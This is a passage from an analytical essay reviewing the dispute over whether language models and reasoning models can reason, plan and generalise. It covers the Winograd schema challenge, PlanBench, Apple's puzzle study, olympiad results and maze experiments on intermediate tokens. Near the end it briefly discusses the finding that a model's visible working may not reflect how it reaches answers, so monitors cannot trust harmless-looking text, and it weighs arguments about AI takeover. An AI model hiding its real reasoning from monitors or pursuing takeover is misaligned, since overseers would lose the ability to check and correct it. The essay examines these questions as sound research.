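This took about 2,000 person-years, and Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc's knowledge was often still not deep or broad enough. Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside the company. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which endorses their criticism of language models, suggests this may be because Cyc is a closed system. A correctable store of facts also helps only with the questions its facts cover, whereas ChatGPT could at least attempt almost any question.

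### A model of the world

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Marcus argued that language models lack a model of the world, meaning an internal account of what things there are, how they affect one another and how a situation changes. He retold an example in which he and Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story to finish. In the story, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold, so you can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 wrote that you drink the juice and "You are now dead." The prompt sounds like a poisoning, and GPT-3 gave it the ending such stories usually have.

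Davis had spent much of his career working out what such an account would contain. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) includes one small piece of it. If an object does not fit into a container, it will not fit into a smaller one, and a larger object will not fit into the original container. This holds for a trophy in a suitcase, a picture on a page and a quart of milk in a bottle. People use the same knowledge to follow a story, load a van or program a robot. A model that applies it in only one of these tasks lacks the kind of knowledge Davis means.

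In spring 2022, people discovered that GPT-3 did better on some problems if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". On his first try, Davis found a question that GPT-3 still got wrong with this prompt. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 replied that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the answer was nine months.

Glaring errors like these show that nobody could rely on GPT-3, but not how often it failed. Marcus and Davis could try only about 150 prompts, all of which they published, and they had to use somebody else's access because OpenAI had not given them their own. The errors are also weak evidence that GPT-3 had "no model of the world", because a system with a patchy model would make them too.

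### Beyond the training examples

Marcus's most general argument, made in the Nautilus essay, was that symbols let a program extrapolate to new cases, while neural networks do well near the examples they have seen and often do poorly further away. For example, a program that applies the rule x = y + 2 returns 14 when y is 12, even if it has never processed 12 before, because the rule applies to any number. Marcus pointed to NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon each time. In a competition that ended in December 2021, a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

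Marcus supported the argument with figures in *Math is hard* (2023). Researchers had trained a language model called MathGLM on 50 million arithmetic records. Its largest version got 85 percent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with ChatGPT's 5 percent, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer, whereas a calculator gets them all right. Marcus concluded that the model works by similarity to its training examples and "never" arrives at the procedure for multiplying. In the early 1990s, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made nearly the same argument about the English past tense. They thought the neural networks of the day could not learn its regular rule.

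The falling scores do not establish this on their own, because someone who used the right procedure carelessly would also do steadily worse on longer numbers. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 single-digit products. A person who gets 99.36 percent of those products right will reach the correct answer about 85 percent of the time, ignoring errors in the additions. Ten-digit numbers take 100 products, and the same person's success rate drops to about 53 percent. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing problems of equal length, some near the training examples and some far from them. Marcus's practical advice not to trust such a model with arithmetic is sound either way.

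The essay was more cautious than its title. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported "scaling laws", regular improvements in how well language models predict text as developers make them larger and give them more data. Marcus replied that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, that these laws might stop holding, and that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all relevant tasks. He wanted to keep neural networks but join them with symbolic tools in neurosymbolic systems, and he cited AlphaGo, the Go program that combines deep learning with a search through possible moves.

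### Deductions that someone can audit

Lenat and Marcus illustrated deduction with a parent who sees a daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? No sentence in the description mentions a smile, but a short chain of common-sense rules leads to one:

1. A daughter is one of her parent's children.
2. People love their children, so the parent loves the girl.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
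4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the parent knows what the girl has accomplished.
5. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the parent is happy.
6. Happy people smile, so the parent is smiling.

The rule behind step 2 is that any person who has a child loves that child, or in logical notation, (∀x)(∀y)((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)). The program assumes that the parent is not smiling, combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and drops the assumption. If anyone asks why, it returns the whole chain of reasoning.

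A chain of reasoning that people can inspect can still lead to a false conclusion, because even when the logic is sound, the rules hold only most of the time. If each of six rules holds in 95 percent of cases, independently of the others, all six hold in about 74 percent. Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. Even at 99 percent per step, a chain of that length would hold only 37 percent of the time. They recognised the problem and suggested, among other things, treating a deduction with suspicion if hardly any human text contains anything like its conclusion, which a language model could check.

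Cyc had also traded completeness for speed, a compromise that planning researchers would recognise. It once included a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle find anything that follows from the stored facts. More than a million queries in a row timed out there, so Lenat's team "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about ten years before the paper appeared. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised methods and can miss an answer that its own facts imply.

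Lenat and Marcus therefore proposed a partnership in which Cyc checks a language model's statements and the model helps translate English into Cyc's notation. In an early trial, GPT-3 was still far from translating reliably. When asked to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it wrote a formula with the date, instead of "you", as the subject of "touched".

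In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on proof methods, tested whether GPT-4 could produce sound deductions by itself. He gave it 21 problems, most of which he had made up so that the model could not have seen the answers, and reported that it solved none. In one, a woman has a heart rate of 75 at 9 am and normal blood pressure at 7 pm, and dies at 11 pm. GPT-4's answer was that it was impossible to be certain whether she was alive at noon.

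In another problem, Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for a case in which P(x) implies Q(x), P(a) is true and Q(a) is false. No such case can exist. GPT-4 answered with "x is even" for P, "x is positive" for Q, and −2 for a. It noted that even numbers are not always positive, but then wrote that all three conditions were met. When Arkoudas questioned it, GPT-4 acknowledged that there might be no such case, then offered a proof that there was one. He thought exchanges like this were more informative than test scores, because a model can pick the right answer for the wrong reasons.

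Arkoudas expected the objection that he had picked out GPT-4's failures, and answered that a car buyer who finds a flat tyre need not admire the other three. This answer works for engineering, where a sorting program that fails on some inputs is faulty. But Arkoudas also claimed that GPT-4 lacked the reasoning competence of an average person. To support that comparison, he needed human results and a fair sample of problems, and he offered neither.

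### The Winograd schema challenge

Hector Levesque, a knowledge-representation researcher at the University of Toronto, had tried in 2010 to design a test that no system could pass without common sense. He built it on a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second has "advocated" in place of "feared".

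"They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, although only one word has changed. People see this at once because they know why a council might refuse a permit. The test takes one sentence at random from each of many such pairs and asks who or what the pronoun refers to. A trick such as choosing the nearest noun gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it succeeds only half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that simple word association could settle. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

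In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) called the questions "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge body of text would probably not help much in answering them. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words would be enough to answer the question about the councilmen correctly. According to Isaak and Michael, who later worked on the challenge, Levesque had gone further and said that anything able to answer a series of these questions was probably thinking in the full sense people reserve for themselves.

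For several years, programs could not pass the test. In a 2016 competition that used related pronoun problems, the best of six programs scored 58 percent. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, and his colleagues used a language model to score 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences. By November another team had reached 90.1 percent, compared with around 95 percent for people.

In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, writing with Kocijan, accepted that language models had beaten the test but denied that the models had common sense. They cited experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who found that scores dropped significantly under stricter marking and different training. They also blamed themselves for assuming that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to as well. The test's sentences covered only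 a few kinds of knowledge, and its designers had not asked for explanations because they saw no clear way to grade them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow problem without solving the problem of understanding.

Simple word association, such as linking racecars with speed, cannot explain most of the models' correct answers. Another group found that it could settle 37 of the 273 sentences. A score of 90.1 percent means about 246 correct answers, so even if all 37 were among them, the model got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89 percent.

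### When is it fair to blame the test?

The designers had good reason to blame their test. Hofstadter gave his warning eight years before models beat it, and the experiments with stricter marking gave independent evidence that the scores were inflated. The designers also suggested that a better test might involve, for example, answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

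But they had to give up part of their original position, because a confident claim about what such systems could do had failed. Either the models had solved the sentences by statistics alone, and it was wrong to call that wildly implausible, or they had picked up some of the relevant knowledge from text and so learned a little common sense without hand-written facts. Kocijan and colleagues chose the first explanation and called their old assumption a mistake.

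Blaming the test becomes an evasion when a critic counts every failure as evidence of a missing ability and every success as a trick, because no result could then count against the critique. A critic can avoid this by naming in advance a result that would change their mind, or by running a test like the planning researchers' renamed problems. The obituary comes close to evasion in one place, where it says that the abilities of systems like ChatGPT, "even if consistent", would not prove that they are intelligent, although inconsistency was one of the critics' main complaints.

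### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander accused Marcus of something similar in June 2022. His post *My Bet* described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

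To support this, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in 2020. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. Asked to add one trophy to two, GPT-2 had answered five, and the newer model answered three. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version four and a half points. The original had said that a person died after drinking cranberry juice, and the newer version did not. He also tried similar problems of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data. He thought some of the remaining failures were the fault of the prompt. In one, a speaker says they grew up in Trenton and the model has to name the language they speak fluently. It chose Spanish, which is a reasonable guess because Americans rarely mention being fluent in English.

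In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus answered that OpenAI had fixed particular examples but not the general weakness, and that he and Davis would easily find new failures in the next model. Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so the retest could not reveal any answers that had become worse. It could also exaggerate improvement, because these models give different answers on different runs. If a model gets each prompt right half the time and never improves, half of its failures will still appear fixed on a retest. When Davis ran the full set of questions, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had become worse.

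Alexander's second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, did not depend on the retest. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. The human brain has 100 trillion, by an estimate that Alexander himself called irresponsible. He argued that GPT-3's mistakes were weak evidence that no system of its kind would ever reason well, because it was a thousand times smaller than the brain and already reasoned better than GPT-2. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63, and raised the question of whether she had a model of the world. He suggested that such models might be what pattern-matching turns into when there is enough of it, though he was close to 50–50 on whether this was true. He also pointed out that a machine could be powerful and dangerous even if nobody thought it deserved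 to be called intelligent.

Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) that he had never claimed to have a proof. He wrote that companies had given scaling a very well-funded trial and that its failures were evidence for trying something else. He put the probability that AGI would need symbol manipulation at 80 percent. He said he would admit he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

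Marcus's position can therefore be refuted, but only by a model that its developers made larger without adding anything else. He and Alexander disagreed less than their tone suggested. Both agreed that the next model would make fewer mistakes but would still make some. They disagreed about whether the improvement would stop short of human ability, and a list of current failures doesn't show how fast failures are disappearing.

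### Which arguments can support a forecast?

The poisoned juice, the resurrected cow and the uncertainty about Mable are errors that particular models made at particular times. They can't support a forecast without a trend, and the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 went against the critics. Marcus did cite some evidence about trends, including studies in which larger models were more fluent but no more truthful. He also cited BIG-bench, a test project with 442 authors, which found that some abilities grew with model size and others did not. An ability that doesn't improve with size is better evidence of a limit than any single mistake, although it can still start to improve later.

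Other arguments start from how a model works. Training a model to predict text does not guarantee that its output is true, so we can safely predict that a bigger network trained in the same way will lack that guarantee too. Arkoudas considered a more ambitious argument of this type, that no language model will ever settle every question in first-order logic because no algorithm can. He saw that this gave sceptics little support, because the same limit applies to every other program, and people can't do it either. He thought it implausible that a language model would come to reason like an average engineer, but he did not think anyone could rule it out in advance, so each system had to be tested. His own results therefore apply only to GPT-4, and they cannot support his remark that it was premature to protect humanity from GPT-4's "descendants".

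Marcus's argument about generalisation relied on the premise that language models can only compare new cases with old ones, which he had inferred from their mistakes in multiplication and elsewhere. A system with that limit will always fail when the new cases are different enough, so the premise would have justified a strong forecast if he had derived it from the models' design. As it was, his "never" was no better supported than any other generalisation from the errors of 2023.

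Even a sound structural argument applies only while the structure stays the same, and a developer can connect a language model to a calculator, a database or a proof checker. Arkoudas thought this was circular, because deciding how to divide up a problem and which tool to call already requires reasoning. It does require some, but dividing up a problem may require much less skill than solving it alone, and a proof checker can reject the model's bad attempts. Arkoudas himself expected proof checking to become more important if the models' reasoning kept improving. The hybrids that Marcus and Lenat recommended would avoid many of the limits they had described, so a forecast about language models working alone did not cover the systems AI companies would build.

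## What happened to the argument when reasoning models arrived?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long working text, its intermediate tokens, before it answers. Within a week, Kambhampati's group had tested o1 on the renamed planning problems that every earlier model had failed, and it solved about half of them. Over the next year, the critics argued less about whether models could solve problems at all, and more about how far the success extended and whether the working text contributed to it.

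### Training with a checker

OpenAI kept o1's design secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1, in January 2025. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, use R1 to explain how this training works:

1. The developer collects many problems whose answers a program can check.
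2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt consists of intermediate tokens followed by a clearly marked answer.
3. The checker scores the answers.
4. Training adjusts the network so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four end in the right answer. Training then makes everything in those four attempts more likely, including any mistakes along the way. The checker tests only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through a mistake gets the same reward as one without mistakes.

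Earlier models had learned mainly by predicting text that people had written. Reasoning models were trained with a method that rewards correct answers and lets the model spend more computation on a problem by writing more. As a result, one premise of the planning researchers' 2024 argument no longer held, that a language model answers hard and easy questions equally fast.

### o1 on PlanBench

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran o1-preview on their 600 standard Blocksworld problems. They also made a fresh set with new random names, in case OpenAI had trained o1 on the old ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a fuller study the following month, added 200 Logistics problems.

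| Problems | Solved by o1-preview | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ordinary names | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Blocksworld, new random names | 37.3% | 111 seconds |
| Logistics, ordinary names | 94% | 84 seconds |
| Logistics, new random names | 52% | 167 seconds |

The best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and no earlier model had reached 5 percent on the version with misleading names. GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of that version even when the group gave it a dictionary for translating those names back into the ordinary ones.

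The scores on renamed problems matter more than the near-perfect score on ordinary ones, because renaming was the test that could distinguish recall from planning. Recall of text about stacking blocks can't explain how o1 solved 224 problems written in strings of random characters. But its score fell 60 points when the names changed, so it still depended heavily on familiar words, though much less than GPT-4 did.

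Longer problems were harder for o1-preview. It solved 26 of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, and most of those 26 were among the shorter ones. The preview version seemed to have a cap on its intermediate tokens, which may have lowered its scores.

The group also made 100 problems impossible by adding a goal that contradicted the others, for example by requiring c to be on d when d had to be on c. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible. For 54 it produced a full plan, which could not work, and for the other 19 it gave an empty answer. It justified some of its wrong answers inventively, in one case counting a goal as met because it had been true earlier in the plan. When the problems used random names, it recognised only 16 percent of the impossible ones and declared 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible.

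One hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 with GPT-4, and the group spent almost $1,900 in the first week. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the standard problems on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second each. A user with a well-specified planning problem therefore had no reason to choose o1. But the comparison is little help in judging o1 on problems that nobody has written out for a planner. Price and speed are also the easiest parts of a new technology to improve.

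### From retriever to "approximate reasoner"

Kambhampati's group changed its position quickly. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that earlier language models could roughly be described as approximate retrievers, while o1 seemed to have been trained to be an "approximate reasoner". They called o1 fundamentally different from the earlier models and guessed that it worked somewhat like AlphaGo, with passages of working text in place of board moves. In the October study, they put o1 into their LLM-Modulo loop and described it as a much better but still fallible source of guesses.

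By putting o1 in a new category, Kambhampati and colleagues could go on saying that language models can't plan. OpenAI had encouraged this by restarting its model numbers at one, and o1 really was trained differently. But the group later described reasoning models as language models with additional training. The new category also narrowed the claim a great deal, to models that only learn to predict and imitate text and then answer directly. By 2025 the leading companies no longer relied on such models for hard problems.

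The group also proposed a reason why the new models did better. In LLM-Modulo, a checker tests the model's guesses while the model is solving a problem. Developers of reasoning models move that step into training, which Kambhampati and colleagues call "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". They connect this with a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of shifting the "test" part of generate-and-test into the generator.

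This account fits the method, and it suggests that the training should work best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can mark the answers. It also explains why correct answers still aren't guaranteed, since the checker is no longer there when a user asks a question. But it is a much weaker reason to deny that the models reason. A child who learns long division from exercises marked by a teacher has also absorbed a verifier's signal, and people don't usually conclude that the child can't divide.

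### Apple's puzzles

The most widely read critique of reasoning models came from outside classical AI. In June 2025, six machine-learning researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles became complex enough (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions in training. In one American competition, people did better on the 2025 test than on the 2024 test, but models did worse, which suggests that the models had learned from the 2024 questions.

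"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each added disc roughly doubles the work. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two sets of n pieces, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

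Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On hard puzzles, both failed completely, which happened at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

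Two further findings were stranger. As puzzles grew harder, the models wrote more intermediate tokens, but near the point of collapse they wrote fewer, although they were well below their token limit. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy did not improve. Providing the method for Checker Jumping made no meaningful difference either.

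Critics from the symbolic tradition immediately took up Apple's reasoning paper. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called it "pretty devastating" and connected it with his own argument about training data and with Kambhampati's work, though he also saw a weakness in the paper. Marcus reported in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that his post had become the most popular in his newsletter's history, with more than 150,000 readers. The *Guardian* published an adaptation. The software developer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

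### Output limits and an impossible crossing

The best-known rebuttal, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. By Lawsen's own account, Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an error-ridden joke that people had mistaken for a refutation. The rebuttal did contain mistakes, some of which Lawsen corrected, but one of its objections was right and the others deserve an answer.

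The correct objection concerned River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving cases that had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version and replied that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also argued that models reached their output limit, or stopped early in anticipation of reaching it. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 discs, which need about 41,000. But models were failing at eight discs, which need only about 2,550. Lawsen accepted this and relied instead on the second explanation, quoting a model that had stopped to avoid making its answer too long. Apple's best reply was that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and around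 move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Abbreviating a known solution would not explain an illegal move so early in it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved discs back and forth endlessly.

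Another objection is that the marking gave no credit for a solution with a single wrong move. If a model makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time, it will solve five discs 73 percent of the time, eight discs 8 percent of the time and ten discs almost never. The graph would look like a collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move had stayed the same. Lawsen made a similar calculation for individual tokens. Apple answered that R1 still failed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. Better evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude made its first error earlier with 12 discs (before move 50) than with ten. With a constant error rate, the first error would come at about the same point in both.

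In the last test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a correct one, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials to draw firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student in a mathematics exam isn't allowed to have a computer solve an integral. Their reply is fair if the question is what the network can work out by itself. But the program matters more for judging what a system can get done, because developers had already begun giving models tools to run code.

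Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only solvable cases, and their result may be the most informative. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle can be solved in 197 crossings by repeating an easy pattern in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and everyone stays with their own agent. The smaller puzzles have no such pattern and few solutions. So the number of moves, which Apple used to measure difficulty, was not a good guide to how well the models would do. They could keep up a simple routine for a long time in one puzzle but failed to sustain a slightly more complicated one in another.

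Apple had shown that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure, even when given the procedure. This is a real weakness, and a surprising one in a computer program. But tests of a handful of models on four puzzles did not establish that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers" to general reasoning, and a very different result challenged that conclusion within six weeks.

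### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The year before, DeepMind's systems had earned a silver-medal score, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. DeepMind's 2025 system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit of four and a half hours, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). It was a reasoning model with additional training on proofs, and it explored several solutions in parallel. DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions and some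 general hints. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the DeepMind system's answers, while OpenAI hired its own judges.

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus (2025) called the companies' performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad "awfully impressive", though they noted that 26 students had done better. Davis had been an outstanding competitor himself. Neither company had explained why its system was so much stronger than earlier ones, so Davis and Marcus saw little reason to assume that the methods would work outside contest mathematics. OpenAI's proofs read like the mutterings of a nervous lecturer, which made them suspect that the system was not a standard language model. They dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year.

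Their caution about generality was reasonable given what the companies had published. The forecast was riskier, and ten months later an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

The Olympiad problems were new, so the systems could not have recalled the answers, though they may well have recalled useful techniques. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that their reasoning is an illusion, but easier to reconcile with Apple's measurements. An Olympiad proof needs a few steps that are very hard to find, while the Tower of Hanoi needs hundreds of steps that are trivial to find and must all be right. A person can be good at the first and bad at the second. The systems also differed, since Apple had tested released models and the medals went to unreleased ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro,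 which broke down at eight discs, averaged only 13 points on the same Olympiad in an independent test. But the gap between released and unreleased models may have been smaller than this suggests. Davis and Marcus noted that two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by leading it through several stages, with specific hints on two of the problems.

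### Are intermediate tokens thoughts?

The intermediate tokens of a reasoning model often read like someone thinking aloud, with phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute". DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" when R1 seemed to have a sudden insight. Apple's researchers also treated the text as a record of the model's thinking when they described a model finding the right solution and then wasting effort on wrong ones.

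Kambhampati and colleagues objected to this. They agree that intermediate tokens improve the answers, but argue that the tokens need not have the meaning a human reader finds in them. Models learn from human writing, so they will produce text in the style of human working whether or not it describes how they reach an answer. The training described above rewards only the answer, so nothing directly pushes the text to be correct. When DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, to stop it mixing English and Chinese, the text became easier to read but the answers became less accurate. The group claims only that users can't rely on the text's meaning, not that the text is always meaningless.

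This is very difficult to check in a large model, because R1 writes pages of ambiguous English about even a small problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a task where a program could check every line of the working.

The working came from A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it explores the cell with the lowest total next. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, so from cell (1, 3) to a goal at (2, 5) it is 1 + 2 = 3. Each time A* adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it writes a line with the cell's position and the two numbers. These lines together are called a trace.

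Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct trace and a correct path. They trained another on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the working for a different one. A third learned from mazes and paths alone. They repeated the first two conditions with a second type of maze, which could contain loops. The table gives the share of new mazes for which each model found a valid path.

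| Training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and far better than the model trained without traces. They never produced a valid trace, but wrote out a search of a different maze before giving the correct path through the maze they had been asked to solve.

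Further training of the kind that produces reasoning models did not make the traces more valid. Afterward, the model with irrelevant traces solved 99.5 percent of mazes without loops but still produced no valid traces. The model with correct traces for looped mazes improved from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent.

The length of the text was no better as a guide to difficulty. A model trained on complicated mazes solved only five of 100 empty grids, where the path is obvious, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. The group concluded that length depends more on how familiar a problem is than on how much computation it needs. If this holds for large models too, Apple's finding that they wrote less as they neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed need not mean that they reduced their effort.

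### From small models to large ones

The maze experiment shows that a model can benefit from producing text unrelated to the problem. This may be because each additional token gives the network another round of computation, regardless of the token's content. The group suspects that the text acts as an addition to the prompt that happens to make a correct answer more likely.

This does not prove that models ignore a trace's content when it is relevant. When the model trained on correct traces solved a maze of a familiar type, its trace was valid 97.7 percent of the time. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers mixed correct and irrelevant traces. Accuracy fell at first and recovered only as most of the traces became irrelevant. They inferred that consistency matters more than meaning. But accuracy would also be expected to dip if models trained on correct traces use them, and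 go wrong when some of the traces become misleading.

These models also differ greatly from the ones people use. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were trained only on mazes, imitating traces the researchers chose. A frontier model generates its own attempts, and training keeps the ones that lead to right answers, which should favour text that helps. In a long calculation, text may help most easily by containing correct intermediate results.

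Some results from larger models are consistent with the maze results. Valmeekam and colleagues obtained broadly similar results with Qwen3 8B, a general language model about twenty times the size of the maze model. Kambhampati and colleagues cite work in which models improved at mathematics and programming after training on text full of wrong calculations. But in these studies too, researchers supplied the faulty text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish the intermediate tokens of their leading models, so nobody outside the companies could run such tests on those tokens.

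*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite side on whether the word "reasoning" applies to these models. It accepts that they do not understand or know things in the sense of having mental states, but holds that imitating the process of reasoning is a way of reasoning. This is compatible with most of what Kambhampati's group found, because a system can reason its way to sound conclusions and still give an unreliable account of how it reached them, as people often do.

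The practical danger is that people will place too much trust in a model's intermediate tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people who saw these tokens, or a summary of them, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. For the same reason, someone who reads the tokens to check whether a model is behaving safely can't assume it is safe just because the text looks harmless.

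## How was the critique used to dismiss catastrophic risk?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments and raised the possibility of "loss of control of our civilization". Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kambhampati's group was testing GPT-4 at about the same time. Its results suggested a simple reply to the warnings, that a machine unable to restack a few blocks is not going to outwit humanity. In full, the argument goes like this:

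1. To take control from people, an AI system would have to make long plans and carry them out without help.
2. Language models cannot make such plans.
3. So the language models we have now cannot take control.
4. Bigger models of the same kind won't be able to make such plans either.
5. So language models will never be able to take control.

The argument is valid, and it is reasonable to compare what a takeover would require with what language models can do. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) builds a formal risk analysis on that comparison. But the conclusion covers only takeovers by language models. To conclude that AI poses no catastrophic risk at all, one must also assume that nobody will build another kind of AI that can plan, and that only a takeover could be a catastrophe.

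### Who claimed what

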